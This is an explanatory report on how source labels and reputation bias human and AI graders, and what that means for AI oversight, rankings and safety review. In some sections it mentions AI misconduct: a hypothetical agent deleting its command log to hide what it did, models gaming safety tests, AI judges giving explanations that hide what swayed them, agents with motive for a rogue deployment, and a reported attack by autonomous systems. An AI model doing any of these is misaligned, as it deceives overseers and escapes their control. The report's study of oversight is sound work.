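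Some individual ratings changed even more. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" to 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95% for "a person" to 0% for "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale suggest that the models associate people with their government's position and mark down statements that don't fit it. This would also explain why the Chinese label slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement on the war in Gaza. But agreeing with a political statement is different from grading its quality, and the researchers picked these examples to illustrate the effect.

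In these examples, the models' explanations mentioned the mismatch with the author's country. AI judges' explanations often omit such influences. Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, found that AI judges relied on irrelevant cues in their instructions without acknowledging them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that AI judges of summaries frequently rationalized their verdicts when researchers changed the labels, but it tested only this task and gives no confidence intervals.

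### Why do some studies find steadier models?

In the fallacy experiment, labels affected AI models' ability to tell sound comments from fallacious ones much less than they affected people's. Nahar and colleagues got similar results when they changed the models' instructions and when they tested two more models. They suggest that sensitivity to labels depends on the task and the model.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, found that both people and models trusted answers to health questions more when the answers had a human label than when they had an AI label. They had 40 people and eight models rate their trust from 1 to 5. People gave the same answers an average of 3.80 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label. All eight models also gave higher ratings with the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

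Differences between model generations can't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results also conflict less than they seem to. In the fallacy experiment, the models rated sound comments lower with an AI label than with a human label, and this gap was larger than the gap the labels produced in people's trust in the health answers. The models looked steady partly because the human label had such a large effect on people's ratings of fallacious comments.

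The bias probably depends on the task too. A judge can find a fallacy by reading the text, but may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a health answer is reliable. A judge asked about trust also has more reason to consider the source. However, labels had large effects on judgments of literary style, which is also visible in the text, perhaps because the models had to choose between two passages.

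The kind of label may matter even more. This table expresses some of the shifts in AI judges' average ratings as a percentage of the full scale:

| Labels compared | What the judges rated | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| AI or no source (Germani and Spitale) | Agreement with statements | Under 1% |
| AI names or human names (Popov) | Writing quality | About 1% |
| Own or another model's (Chae and colleagues) | Research proposals overall | 2% |
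| AI or human (Nahar and colleagues) | Logic of sound comments | 5–8% |
| Own or another model's (Chae and colleagues) | Story ingredients | 7% |
| Person from China or no source (Germani and Spitale) | Agreement on international relations | 3–24% |

The largest shifts came from a label that suggested what the author would be expected to believe about the subject. This resembles the finding that a specific accusation of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, while a general warning about bias did not. But the rows in the table also differ in task and model, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference is due to the label.

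It isn't clear that newer models avoid the bias. Names changed the average scores in Popov's studies by much less than the largest shifts in the blog post ratings, but a filename is easier to overlook than an author's name. All ten judges that Chae and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still gave higher grades to work described as their own.

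## How could the bias distort human oversight of AI?

A system's reputation can be fair evidence about an answer that the grader can't check. Relying on it is a problem when the grade should measure only the answer, or when someone later treats the grade as new evidence about the system.

### When a reputation is evidence

Suppose a grader thinks, from the text alone, that an answer deserves about a 5 out of 10, but isn't sure. Before reading it, the grader expected a certain grade from this system, which statisticians call a prior. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the two. If the uncertainty about each follows a bell curve, the best estimate weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

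estimate = (text precision × text grade + prior precision × prior) / (text precision + prior precision)

When the text and the prior are equally precise, the grader's estimate is halfway between them. If the text alone suggests a 5, a system with a prior of 7 gets a 6 and a system with a prior of 4 gets a 4.5. The same answer gets grades 1.5 points apart even though no grader has reasoned badly.

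This defense of label effects holds only if the prior comes from something informative, such as the system's earlier answers. An advertisement hardly qualifies. Reputation should also matter less when the grader can check more of the answer. If the text is four times as precise as the prior, the two grades are 5.4 and 4.8, a gap of 0.6 points instead of 1.5. Graders who can verify every line should show almost no label effect, so the human label's large effect on ratings of fallacious comments is hard to justify as sensible inference.

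The 6 is the best guess for someone deciding whether to rely on the first system's answer, but a developer checking whether a new version of a chatbot is worse needs the 5. If the old version's answers deserved a 7 and the new version's deserve a 5, graders who include the old reputation will report a 6, and the developer will see only half of the decline.

### Counting a reputation twice

The larger problem comes when those grades go back into the reputation. Suppose someone keeps a running reputation for two systems and updates it after each answer by averaging the old reputation with the new grade. Both systems now give an answer that looks like a 5:

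| | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reputation | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| New reputation, from text-only grades | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| New reputation, from grades that include the old one | 6.5 | 4.25 | 2.25 |

In the last row, the old reputation counts twice, first in the grader's 6 or 4.5 and again in the update. System A's new reputation is therefore three-quarters old reputation and one-quarter evidence from the answer. After five answers that all look like a 5, text-only grades would leave the systems' reputations 0.09 points apart, while grades influenced by reputation would leave them 0.71 apart.

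So a system can keep an undeserved lead for a long time even when every grader reasons correctly. If the graders are making a mistake, it is that they report their conclusions when the person keeping the record needs their observations.

### What a trusted name does to a safety reviewer

Safety reviewers often decide whether to flag an output as harmful. Psychologists study such decisions with signal detection theory, which assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who flags everything above some threshold. In an invented example, suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both harmful and harmless outputs, but harmful ones look 1.5 standard deviations more suspicious on average. A reviewer who sets the threshold at the midpoint, 0.75 above the harmless average, misses 22.7% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 22.7% of harmless ones.

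Suppose a trusted name on the outputs makes the reviewer need slightly more reason for suspicion before flagging one. If the threshold rises by 0.3, misses (harmful outputs left unflagged) increase to 32.6% and false alarms (harmless outputs flagged) fall to 14.7%. A distrusted name that lowered the threshold by 0.3 would reduce misses to 14.7% but raise false alarms to 32.6%.

The trusted name's effect would be hard to notice in practice. Among 1,000 outputs of which 10 are harmful, the reviewer at the midpoint flags about 232, 8 of them correctly. With the trusted name, the reviewer flags about 152, 7 of them correctly. The team has a third less work to follow up, and a larger share of its flags are correct. The only drawback is one more missed harmful output, which the team may never find out about.

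The higher threshold could also be reasonable. With these curves, a reviewer who wants the best trade-off between misses and false alarms should raise the threshold by ln(k)/1.5 when the odds that an output is harmful are lower by a factor of k. A rise of 0.3 is therefore right if the reviewer knows that the trusted system's outputs have about 36% lower odds of being harmful (k ≈ 1.57).

But reviewers often flag outputs to find out how safe a system is. In the example, both systems produce ten harmful outputs per thousand, yet the trusted one gets 34% fewer flags. Anyone who compares the flag counts will conclude that the trusted system is about a third safer, which is nearly the difference in safety that would have justified the leniency. The data then seem to confirm the reviewers' assumption that the system is safer, although that assumption caused the difference in flags.

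A label might instead make harmful and harmless outputs harder to tell apart, for example because reviewers read less carefully. This table adds that case, with the average difference in suspicion falling from 1.5 to 0.9:

| Reviewer | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No label, threshold at the midpoint | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Trusted name raises the threshold by 0.3 | 32.6% | 14.7% |
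| Trusted name reduces the difference to 0.9 | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Difference still 0.9, but a stricter threshold | 22.7% | 44.0% |

The miss rate is the same in the middle two rows, so a team that measured only misses couldn't tell which problem its reviewers had. Telling reviewers to be stricter would fix a shifted threshold. But if they have become worse at distinguishing good outputs from bad, as people did under the human label in the fallacy experiment, being stricter would bring misses back down only if they also flagged 44% of harmless outputs.

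### Why more graders don't help

Averaging more grades makes the result look more certain without removing a bias that the graders share, such as halo error. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of graders, so if single grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.15.

Suppose an answer deserves a 6.4, but a trusted name raises its grades by 0.6 on average. A hundred graders will give it an average of about 7.0, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.3, which excludes the correct grade. The margin for a single grader would be wide enough to include it easily. Collecting more grades narrows the margin without removing the bias, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong grade.

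Averaging many grades doesn't remove the bias, even if every grader follows Bayes' rule. If a thousand graders each give equal weight to a text-only grade of about 5 and the same prior of 7, their average is still about 6. If their errors were independent, averaging the text-only grades first and then applying the prior once would give almost exactly 5.

Rankings have the same problem. A win rate becomes a gap in Elo points through this formula:

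Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

Two equally good systems should each win half of their comparisons, which makes the gap between their Elo ratings 0. If one system's name raises its win rate to 55%, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45), or about 35 points. After 100 comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate is about ten percentage points, so 55% still looks like a tie. After 10,000 comparisons, the margin is about one percentage point, and the lead looks certain.

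The 55% figure is invented, but real shifts can be larger when people choose between a human's text and an AI's. In the rephrasing test by Zhu and colleagues, correct labels lowered the AI's rating by the equivalent of about 114 Elo points.

### How a reputation could get into training data

A trusted name is most likely to affect training data when a company trains on comparisons between different models and the graders can tell which model wrote each answer.

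In a hypothetical case, models A and B are equally good, but A wins 55% of comparisons because graders trust its name. A uses bulleted lists in 80% of its answers and B in 20%, and the graders don't care about lists. In 94% of the pairs where only one answer has a list, that answer is A's, so answers with lists win about 54% of those pairs. A reward model trained only on the text will learn to score answers with lists slightly higher. The developer may then use it to train a third model to write more lists.

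Removing the name from the records wouldn't help, because by this point it is no longer in the data. It is unclear how much this happens in practice, but an experiment with expressed style shows that an impression of the author can affect grades for accuracy, and that preference training might then strengthen the style that created the impression.

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models answer in different tones. One hidden instruction told the model to write authoritatively, as if it knew the topic well, and another told it to write cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for errors. To estimate the real error rates, the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error.

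The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Combining several people's judgments of each answer didn't prevent this, as one would expect if people shared the same bias. However, the researchers weren't neutral judges, since they knew what they were testing.

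An earlier result in the same paper looks like a horn effect. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written to a different request. Such answers would seem irrelevant, but their facts were no worse than usual. Crowdworkers still marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request.

More assertive answers also got higher overall grades, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that people reward confidence, because better answers may sound more confident. Llama 2, which its developers had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. That is some evidence that preference training increases assertiveness, but Llama 2 differed from the others in many ways, and all these models are now very old. Similarly, if people grade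 a caring chatbot more leniently, training on their grades will favor whatever makes a chatbot seem caring.

### Would expert graders be less affected?

Most of the experiments behind these worries used members of the public. Professional reviewers of AI systems know much more, and Bayes' rule suggests that this could either shrink a label effect or leave it unchanged. Experts can learn more from the text, which should reduce the weight they give to reputation, but they also tend to have firmer opinions about particular companies and models. If an expert's text grade and prior are both four times as precise as a layperson's, the expert will give them the same relative weights as the layperson does, and the expert's grades for the two systems will still be 1.5 points apart.

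The evidence on experts is limited. In Shekar and colleagues' small, unrandomized comparison, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers more harshly, and teachers have shown a horn effect when rating children. Neither result comes from AI safety reviewers, so it is an extrapolation to say that such reviewers would raise or lower a threshold because of a name.

Graders can also miss errors because they lack knowledge, as members of the public did with unlabeled medical answers. Experts should miss fewer errors, and for technical outputs their knowledge may matter more than whether the name affects them.

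### Deciding whether an incident was deliberate

Reviewers' beliefs about an AI system's character probably matter most when they have to work out why it did something. Suppose an AI agent finishes a task and deletes the record of its commands. It may have been tidying up or hiding something. After studying the details, two reviewers agree that the details are three times as likely if the agent was hiding something as if it was tidying up.

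One reviewer trusts the company's models and had put the odds of concealment in such a case at 1 to 9. The evidence triples those odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The other reviewer has heard that the models are manipulative and had started at even odds, so the same evidence gives 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If the company calls an incident deliberate whenever that is more likely than not, the two reviewers will record opposite verdicts, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

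The verdicts then become part of the model's history. Someone who reads only that the trusted reviewer's case was an accident may start the next investigation at odds of 1 to 9 again, or lower, although the deleted record should have raised them to 1 to 3. Several such incidents in a row could each look like an isolated accident to an investigator who never considers them together. With a distrusted system, the same process could turn several ambiguous incidents into an apparent history of deception.

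Real reviewers may not be as careful as these two. In the study by Murray and colleagues, people blamed someone more when they learned he had a relevant vice, even if they already knew he had acted on purpose. If that holds for AI incidents, a bad reputation could make an incident seem more serious as well as more deliberate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The outside evaluators with the deepest access to AI systems can't avoid knowing which companies made those systems. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*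 named four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

These evaluators need to know a great deal about what they are judging. OpenAI's description of their access includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR uses codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models to prevent leaks, but these don't hide the model's identity from the evaluators. People use the codenames even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is (METR, 2026).

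Their task also leaves much room for prior beliefs. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She also points out that models may have learned to game the tests companies use. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, it reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). By the formula above, the less precise the evidence is, the more a reasonable evaluator will rely on what they already believed about the company and its models.

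Some oversight questions depend more than others on beliefs about an AI's character. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Evaluators can test what an agent is able to do, but to judge its motive they have to infer something like character from its behavior. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. The second, reassuring finding is about ability, so a mistaken impression of the agents' motives would distort it less.

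METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it doesn't simply defer to the company. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR said that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's low estimate of the risk in its August report but thought its models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. But an evaluator can criticize a company and still be more lenient than they would have been with the same evidence from a company they distrusted. Nobody can tell from the reviews alone whether this happened, because METR didn't also review the same evidence under another company's name.

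A label effect is also different from a conflict of interest, although both could make an evaluator lenient. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, but it discloses that it uses significant amounts of free access to their models. In its report on the four companies, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the project's design and some smaller judgments, such as which redactions to oppose. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the field's independence guidelines overlook pending job offers and can't stop evaluators from worrying about future access. Even perfect rules on money and jobs wouldn't remove a label effect, because evaluators with nothing to gain can still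 have a good or bad opinion of a company.

Working inside a company might change that opinion. An evaluator who likes the staff could come to see their models more favorably, much as students who liked a lecturer also liked his accent. This is speculation, since none of the experiments studied anyone in that position. But keeping evaluators away from staff gives them less evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that some employees can talk freely to Apollo Research's evaluators only if OpenAI has approved them in advance, and that no outside evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators with less evidence have to rely on what they thought of OpenAI before they arrived. For some, that opinion will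 include the attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

AI companies also influence which results the public can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI but can't publish results about it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets the evaluators publicly explain the limits of their work, so readers at least know that something is missing.

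When METR studied AI research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But readers can't examine the redacted evidence, so their trust in those conclusions has to depend largely on their opinion of METR.

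## Does hiding the source solve the problem, and what else helps?

In blind grading, graders don't see the source label, so a company's name or a warning about manipulation can't affect the grade. But graders can still form an impression of the system from its answers, and some may recognize it.

### What blinding removes

An experiment on peer review suggests that an author's name can matter a lot, even to experts. In a 2022 study, Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper to several hundred researchers for review. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, who was little known. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. Hiding the names therefore removed both Smith's advantage and Inoua's disadvantage.

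An author's Nobel Prize is some evidence that a paper is sound, but the editor already knows about the prize and needs the reviewer to assess the text. Similarly, a developer who collects grades on an AI system's answers needs graders to assess the answers themselves.

### Political impressions of unnamed models

Hiding the name doesn't stop readers from forming an opinion of the author. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models, without the models' names. The answers covered 30 political topics, such as whether to keep the death penalty, and the researchers collected 180,126 judgments of political slant.

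Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. People saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Since nobody saw a name, these differences must come from the text. People saw the second-most left-wing slant in xAI's models, again contrary to the company's political reputation.

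These impressions were also related to grades for quality. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Republicans rated right-leaning answers higher than Democrats did, and Democrats rated left-leaning answers higher than Republicans did. But both groups and independents gave much higher ratings to answers without a slant. So graders' politics still mattered when the names were hidden, though less than whether the answer seemed balanced.

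Some of this may be fair grading, because a one-sided answer to a contested question leaves things out. People who disliked an answer for other reasons may also have been more likely to call it slanted. The researchers partly addressed that problem by instructing models to be neutral. People found the resulting answers less biased and better, although answers that cover both sides may also be more thorough.

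### How Arena hides names

The best-known system of blind grading for AI is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the rankings exclude votes people cast after seeing the names and votes from a separate mode in which visitors choose which models to compare.

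Visitors can try to get around this by asking a model its name. Arena uses a language model to find such conversations and discards their votes. These made up less than 4% of the total in July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under code names and try several versions before choosing one to release (Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*). The code names hide the developer's reputation, but they don't stop the developer from choosing the version with the most appealing style. In 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 model that did very well. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

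### Correcting votes for style

Arena has tried to separate the effect of style from the rest of an answer's quality. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula that turns votes into ratings:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(rating A − rating B + style weight × style difference))

A computer finds the ratings and the style weight that best fit all the votes. For length, the style difference is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, before rescaling. An answer of 500 tokens (words or parts of words) against one of 520 gives about −0.02, while 20 against 40 gives −0.33. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the style weight accounts for some of that advantage, and those wins raise the models' ratings less.

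Li and colleagues corrected for length, headers, bold text and lists. Length mattered by far the most. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

In April 2025, LMArena extended the correction to emojis and tone. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 98 Elo points. But tone seemed to matter much less once the formula included length, whose weight was about eight times that of a very positive tone. Emojis had almost no effect. The customized Llama 4 model fell in the corrected ranking.

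These results don't prove that voters reward cheerfulness, because people may be voting against errors if grumpy answers are also wrong more often. One of LMArena's examples of a negative tone is a rather dismissive answer to a riddle, which wrongly gives a girl called Sally seven sisters instead of one. Oddly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. LMArena's example of a very negative answer is a blunt statement that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, which is the right response to a silly question.

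Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with length. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better, so correcting for length can take away credit it deserves. Researchers have to vary style at random to measure the effect of style alone.

### Recognizing a model without its name

Software can often identify a model from its writing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that programs trained to tell models' answers apart remained about as accurate after another model paraphrased the answers, so a model's favorite words aren't the only clue. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested ten models hidden behind random code names. A scoring method identified all ten from their one-word answers to more than 90 questions, and eight from the best twenty questions alone.

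AI judges may be able to do something similar. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), leading models identified many human authors from a single text, without searching the web or choosing from a list of names. The paper also lists AI models' stylistic habits, such as spaced dashes in news stories or mixed curly and straight quotation marks. *WorkFactory* (2026) instructs an AI judge not to guess a model's identity from its style or filenames. But it is hard to tell whether a judge has obeyed, especially since AI judges often don't mention what influenced them.

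People seem to be worse at this. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) reviews several studies in which people failed to distinguish AI writing from human writing, including one with applied linguists. But the AI texts came from models no newer than GPT-4. The studies also didn't ask people to tell one AI from another, which may be easier for someone who uses a particular chatbot every day.

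Data from Arena suggest that familiarity affects ratings even when the model's name is hidden. In 2026, the site began turning some ordinary chats into blind comparisons partway through. Models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, and Arena now corrects for this. Some visitors may have recognized the company's style. Others may have preferred an answer that fitted the rest of the conversation, or already liked that company's style, without knowing whose answer it was.

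Recognizing the source matters only if it affects the grade. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), raters who could tell AI answers from therapists' answers didn't give clearly different ratings (p = 0.27). But the estimate is consistent with anything from about 46% lower to 19% higher odds of a higher rating, so a substantial effect is still possible. Developers could check whether their own graders recognize the source by asking them to guess it after each grade. If the guesses are no better than chance, blinding has probably worked. Even wrong guesses could affect grades, though, so developers could also check whether answers that graders attribute to one company get better grades.

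### Do warm answers get better ratings?

A chatbot's style can affect ratings even if graders have no idea who made it. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 58 people talk to a chatbot whose warmth and competence varied. The researchers instructed it to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of each quality, and every participant tried all nine combinations. This table shows how much ratings changed, on a scale from 1 to 7, when one quality went from minimal to maximal:

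| Rating | More warmth | More competence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | No clear effect |
| Perceived competence | +0.40 | +2.97 |
| Perceived warmth | +2.83 | +0.86 |

Competence affected trust about four times as much as warmth did, which is reassuring. Still, participants thought the warm chatbot was more competent and the competent one was warmer. This looks like a halo effect, though the chatbot might also have given fuller answers when instructed to be friendly. Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came from the increase from minimal to medium warmth (0.54 points), so people may have been marking down a cold chatbot more than rewarding a very friendly one.

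*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found that a humanlike style didn't increase trust overall. In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and a factual tone. The most humanlike one had a name, used informal language, varied its response times and was designed to build a relationship with the user.

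People rated the second version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale and sent it more messages (d = 0.25). But they didn't think it was more competent or intelligent. They also played a game with real rewards in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The amounts were practically the same for both versions (d = 0.002), and the study had enough participants to rule out a difference larger than d = 0.2.

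The two studies may disagree because they made different comparisons. A chatbot told to show minimal warmth may be unpleasant, whereas a factual one may seem normal. Kadambi and colleagues also let each person try every version, which makes the differences more noticeable. And someone can say they trust a chatbot's relationship advice without wanting to give it any points.

The effect of style may also depend on where graders live. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found signs that humanlike design increased trust in Brazil, while one humanlike version reduced it in Japan. They tested each version with only about 100 people per country and describe these results as exploratory. If the results replicate, a developer could get a different ranking of the same models by hiring graders in a different country.

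### When is style part of the answer?

Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, because a chatbot has to communicate well. Suppose two replies to the person with a lump under the skin give the same advice, but one is calm and kind and the other is curt. The kind reply should probably get a higher grade for overall helpfulness, but both should get the same grade for medical accuracy.

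Confidence is harder to classify as style, because "this is certainly harmless" is a stronger claim than "this is probably harmless". A grader who knows that some such lumps are dangerous should mark the first answer down for accuracy. An assertive tone is useful if the system is more assertive when it is more likely to be right, but it misleads people when it makes them miss errors, as happened to the crowdworkers in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues.

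Developers can test whether style misleads graders by rewriting an answer in a different tone, checking that its claims haven't changed, and giving the two versions to different graders. If the accuracy grades differ, the style has affected them when it shouldn't have.

Evaluators can also check the claims separately. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that gives 25% of the weight to factual accuracy. AI systems pick out claims from a random sample of the answers and check them against the web. After checking more than two million claims, Arena found only a weak positive relationship between how much people liked a model and how accurate it was, so votes are a poor substitute for checking facts. Most of the top models by human preference lost points as accuracy counted for more. This doesn't prove that their style had fooled people, because models that lead on one measure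 tend to do less well on another that is only weakly related to it.

This matters more now that automatic graders are trained on people's votes. In July 2026, Arena began ranking some models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). If voters favor answers just for being long, those reward models may have learned to do the same.

### Auditing graders with swapped labels

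Some graders have to know which AI system wrote an answer, and others work it out. Their employer can still measure how much this affects their grades by randomly swapping the labels on some answers. For example, half the graders could see an answer under the name of the system that wrote it, and the other half under a rival's name, as in a same-text experiment.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, at the usual 5% significance level, an audit in which each person grades one answer needs about this many people:

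graders per label = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For the AI penalty that Festor and colleagues found for breakup advice (d = 0.26), this gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.0676, or about 232 graders per label and 464 in total. Halving the effect would quadruple the number:

| Effect (d) | Graders per label |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 |
| 0.26 | 232 |
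| 0.20 | 392 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |

With 232 graders per label, the margin of error on d would be about ±0.18, so finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that the label is harmless. Testing whether a label makes graders worse at telling good answers from bad ones takes more people. If the label changes the gap between the grades of good and bad answers by d = 0.26, and each person still grades one answer, the audit needs about 1,860 people.

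Most companies don't have that many expert graders. With 30 graders, 15 per label, this kind of audit could reliably detect only a very large effect, about d = 1.

A within-grader design, in which each person grades answers under both labels, needs far fewer people. It compares each grader with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some are stricter than others. If a person's two grades have a correlation of 0.5, about 116 people who each grade two answers give the same statistical power as 464 who each grade one. Having each person grade more answers also helps. Thirty experts who each graded 20 answers under each label could detect an average effect of d = 0.26, unless the label affected some of them very differently from others.

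People who see both labels, however, may guess what the audit is for and try to grade consistently. Seeing the labels together can also exaggerate their effect, as the study of Airbnb profiles suggested. And since graders would remember an answer they had already graded, each person needs different answers under each label. The auditor should randomize which answers go with which label for each grader.

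Swapping labels also misleads the graders. Professionals may object, and a false name could end up in a real safety record if nobody corrected it. A more honest audit would show half the graders the true label and the rest no label. This measures how much the real name changes the grade, although graders without a label may still guess the source.

### Grading before the name appears

Another option is to have people grade the answer blind, then reveal the source and let them revise the grade. The developer keeps both grades. The blind grade can go into the system's record without counting its old reputation twice, and the revised grade can help someone decide whether to rely on the answer.

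Forensic scientists have a similar procedure, called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners record what they see in the crime-scene evidence before they learn about the suspect. One reason for it is an experiment that Dror and colleagues published in 2006. They gave five experienced fingerprint experts pairs of prints that each had declared a match years earlier, and told them that the prints came from a famous case of mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their conclusions, though five people are too few to show how common such changes are.

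No published trials seem to have tested this procedure for grading AI answers. People may stick to their first grade to avoid looking inconsistent, so the change after the reveal may understate how much the name would have influenced them. Keeping the first grade also doesn't help if the answer's style has already misled the grader.

### Separate graders and specific questions

A developer who wants grades for helpfulness, honesty and safety can ask three people to grade one quality each, so that one person's impression doesn't affect all three grades. In the earlier invented example, the impression accounted for 60% of the variance in the total when one person gave all the grades. With three people whose impressions are independent, this falls to 33%. If all three have heard that the system is manipulative, however, their impressions aren't independent and separating the grades helps much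 less, so it works better together with blinding.

Detailed rubrics may help by giving graders specific things to check. "Does the reply tell the user to see a doctor?" leaves less room for an impression than "Is the reply responsible?" But Hosking and colleagues found, using irrelevant answers, that telling people what to judge isn't always enough.

Some graders also have to give evidence for their decisions. The experts in *GDPval* wrote detailed justifications, and the AI judge in *WorkFactory* has to point to evidence in both submissions. Other people can check this evidence, but it may not have led to the decision, because graders can choose a winner first and find reasons afterwards, as AI judges seem to do when the labels change. Warning graders about bias is easier, but warnings have tended to change people's opinion of a chatbot more than its influence on them.

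### Planting errors

All these methods compare grades with other grades. To find out whether a trusted name makes safety reviewers miss harmful outputs, a developer needs outputs it already knows are harmful. It can mix these in with ordinary outputs, randomly vary the name on them and count how many the reviewers catch under each name. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

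In the earlier example, a trusted name raised the share of harmful outputs that reviewers missed from 22.7% to 32.6%. An audit would need about 317 planted harmful outputs under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assuming the decisions are independent. It should also include outputs known to be harmless, because otherwise a name that makes reviewers flag everything will look like an improvement.

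The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who easily catch crude errors may still miss a subtle omission in a fluent answer. Planting too many could also change how reviewers work, since they will probably be more suspicious if they expect one output in ten to be harmful than if they expect one in a hundred.

### When graders need to know the source

Hiding the source is often impossible when evaluators work inside an AI company. It can also fail for ordinary answers, because a chatbot may state its own name, mention a feature that only one product has, or refuse a request in a recognizable way.

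In other cases, graders could work blind but would lose information they need. Someone investigating why an AI agent deleted a record of its commands should know whether the same model has done this before. A grader may also need to know what a chatbot is for. If a supplement seller runs it, for example, a reply recommending a supplement could be part of a pattern of putting sales ahead of health, and no single reply would reveal that pattern.

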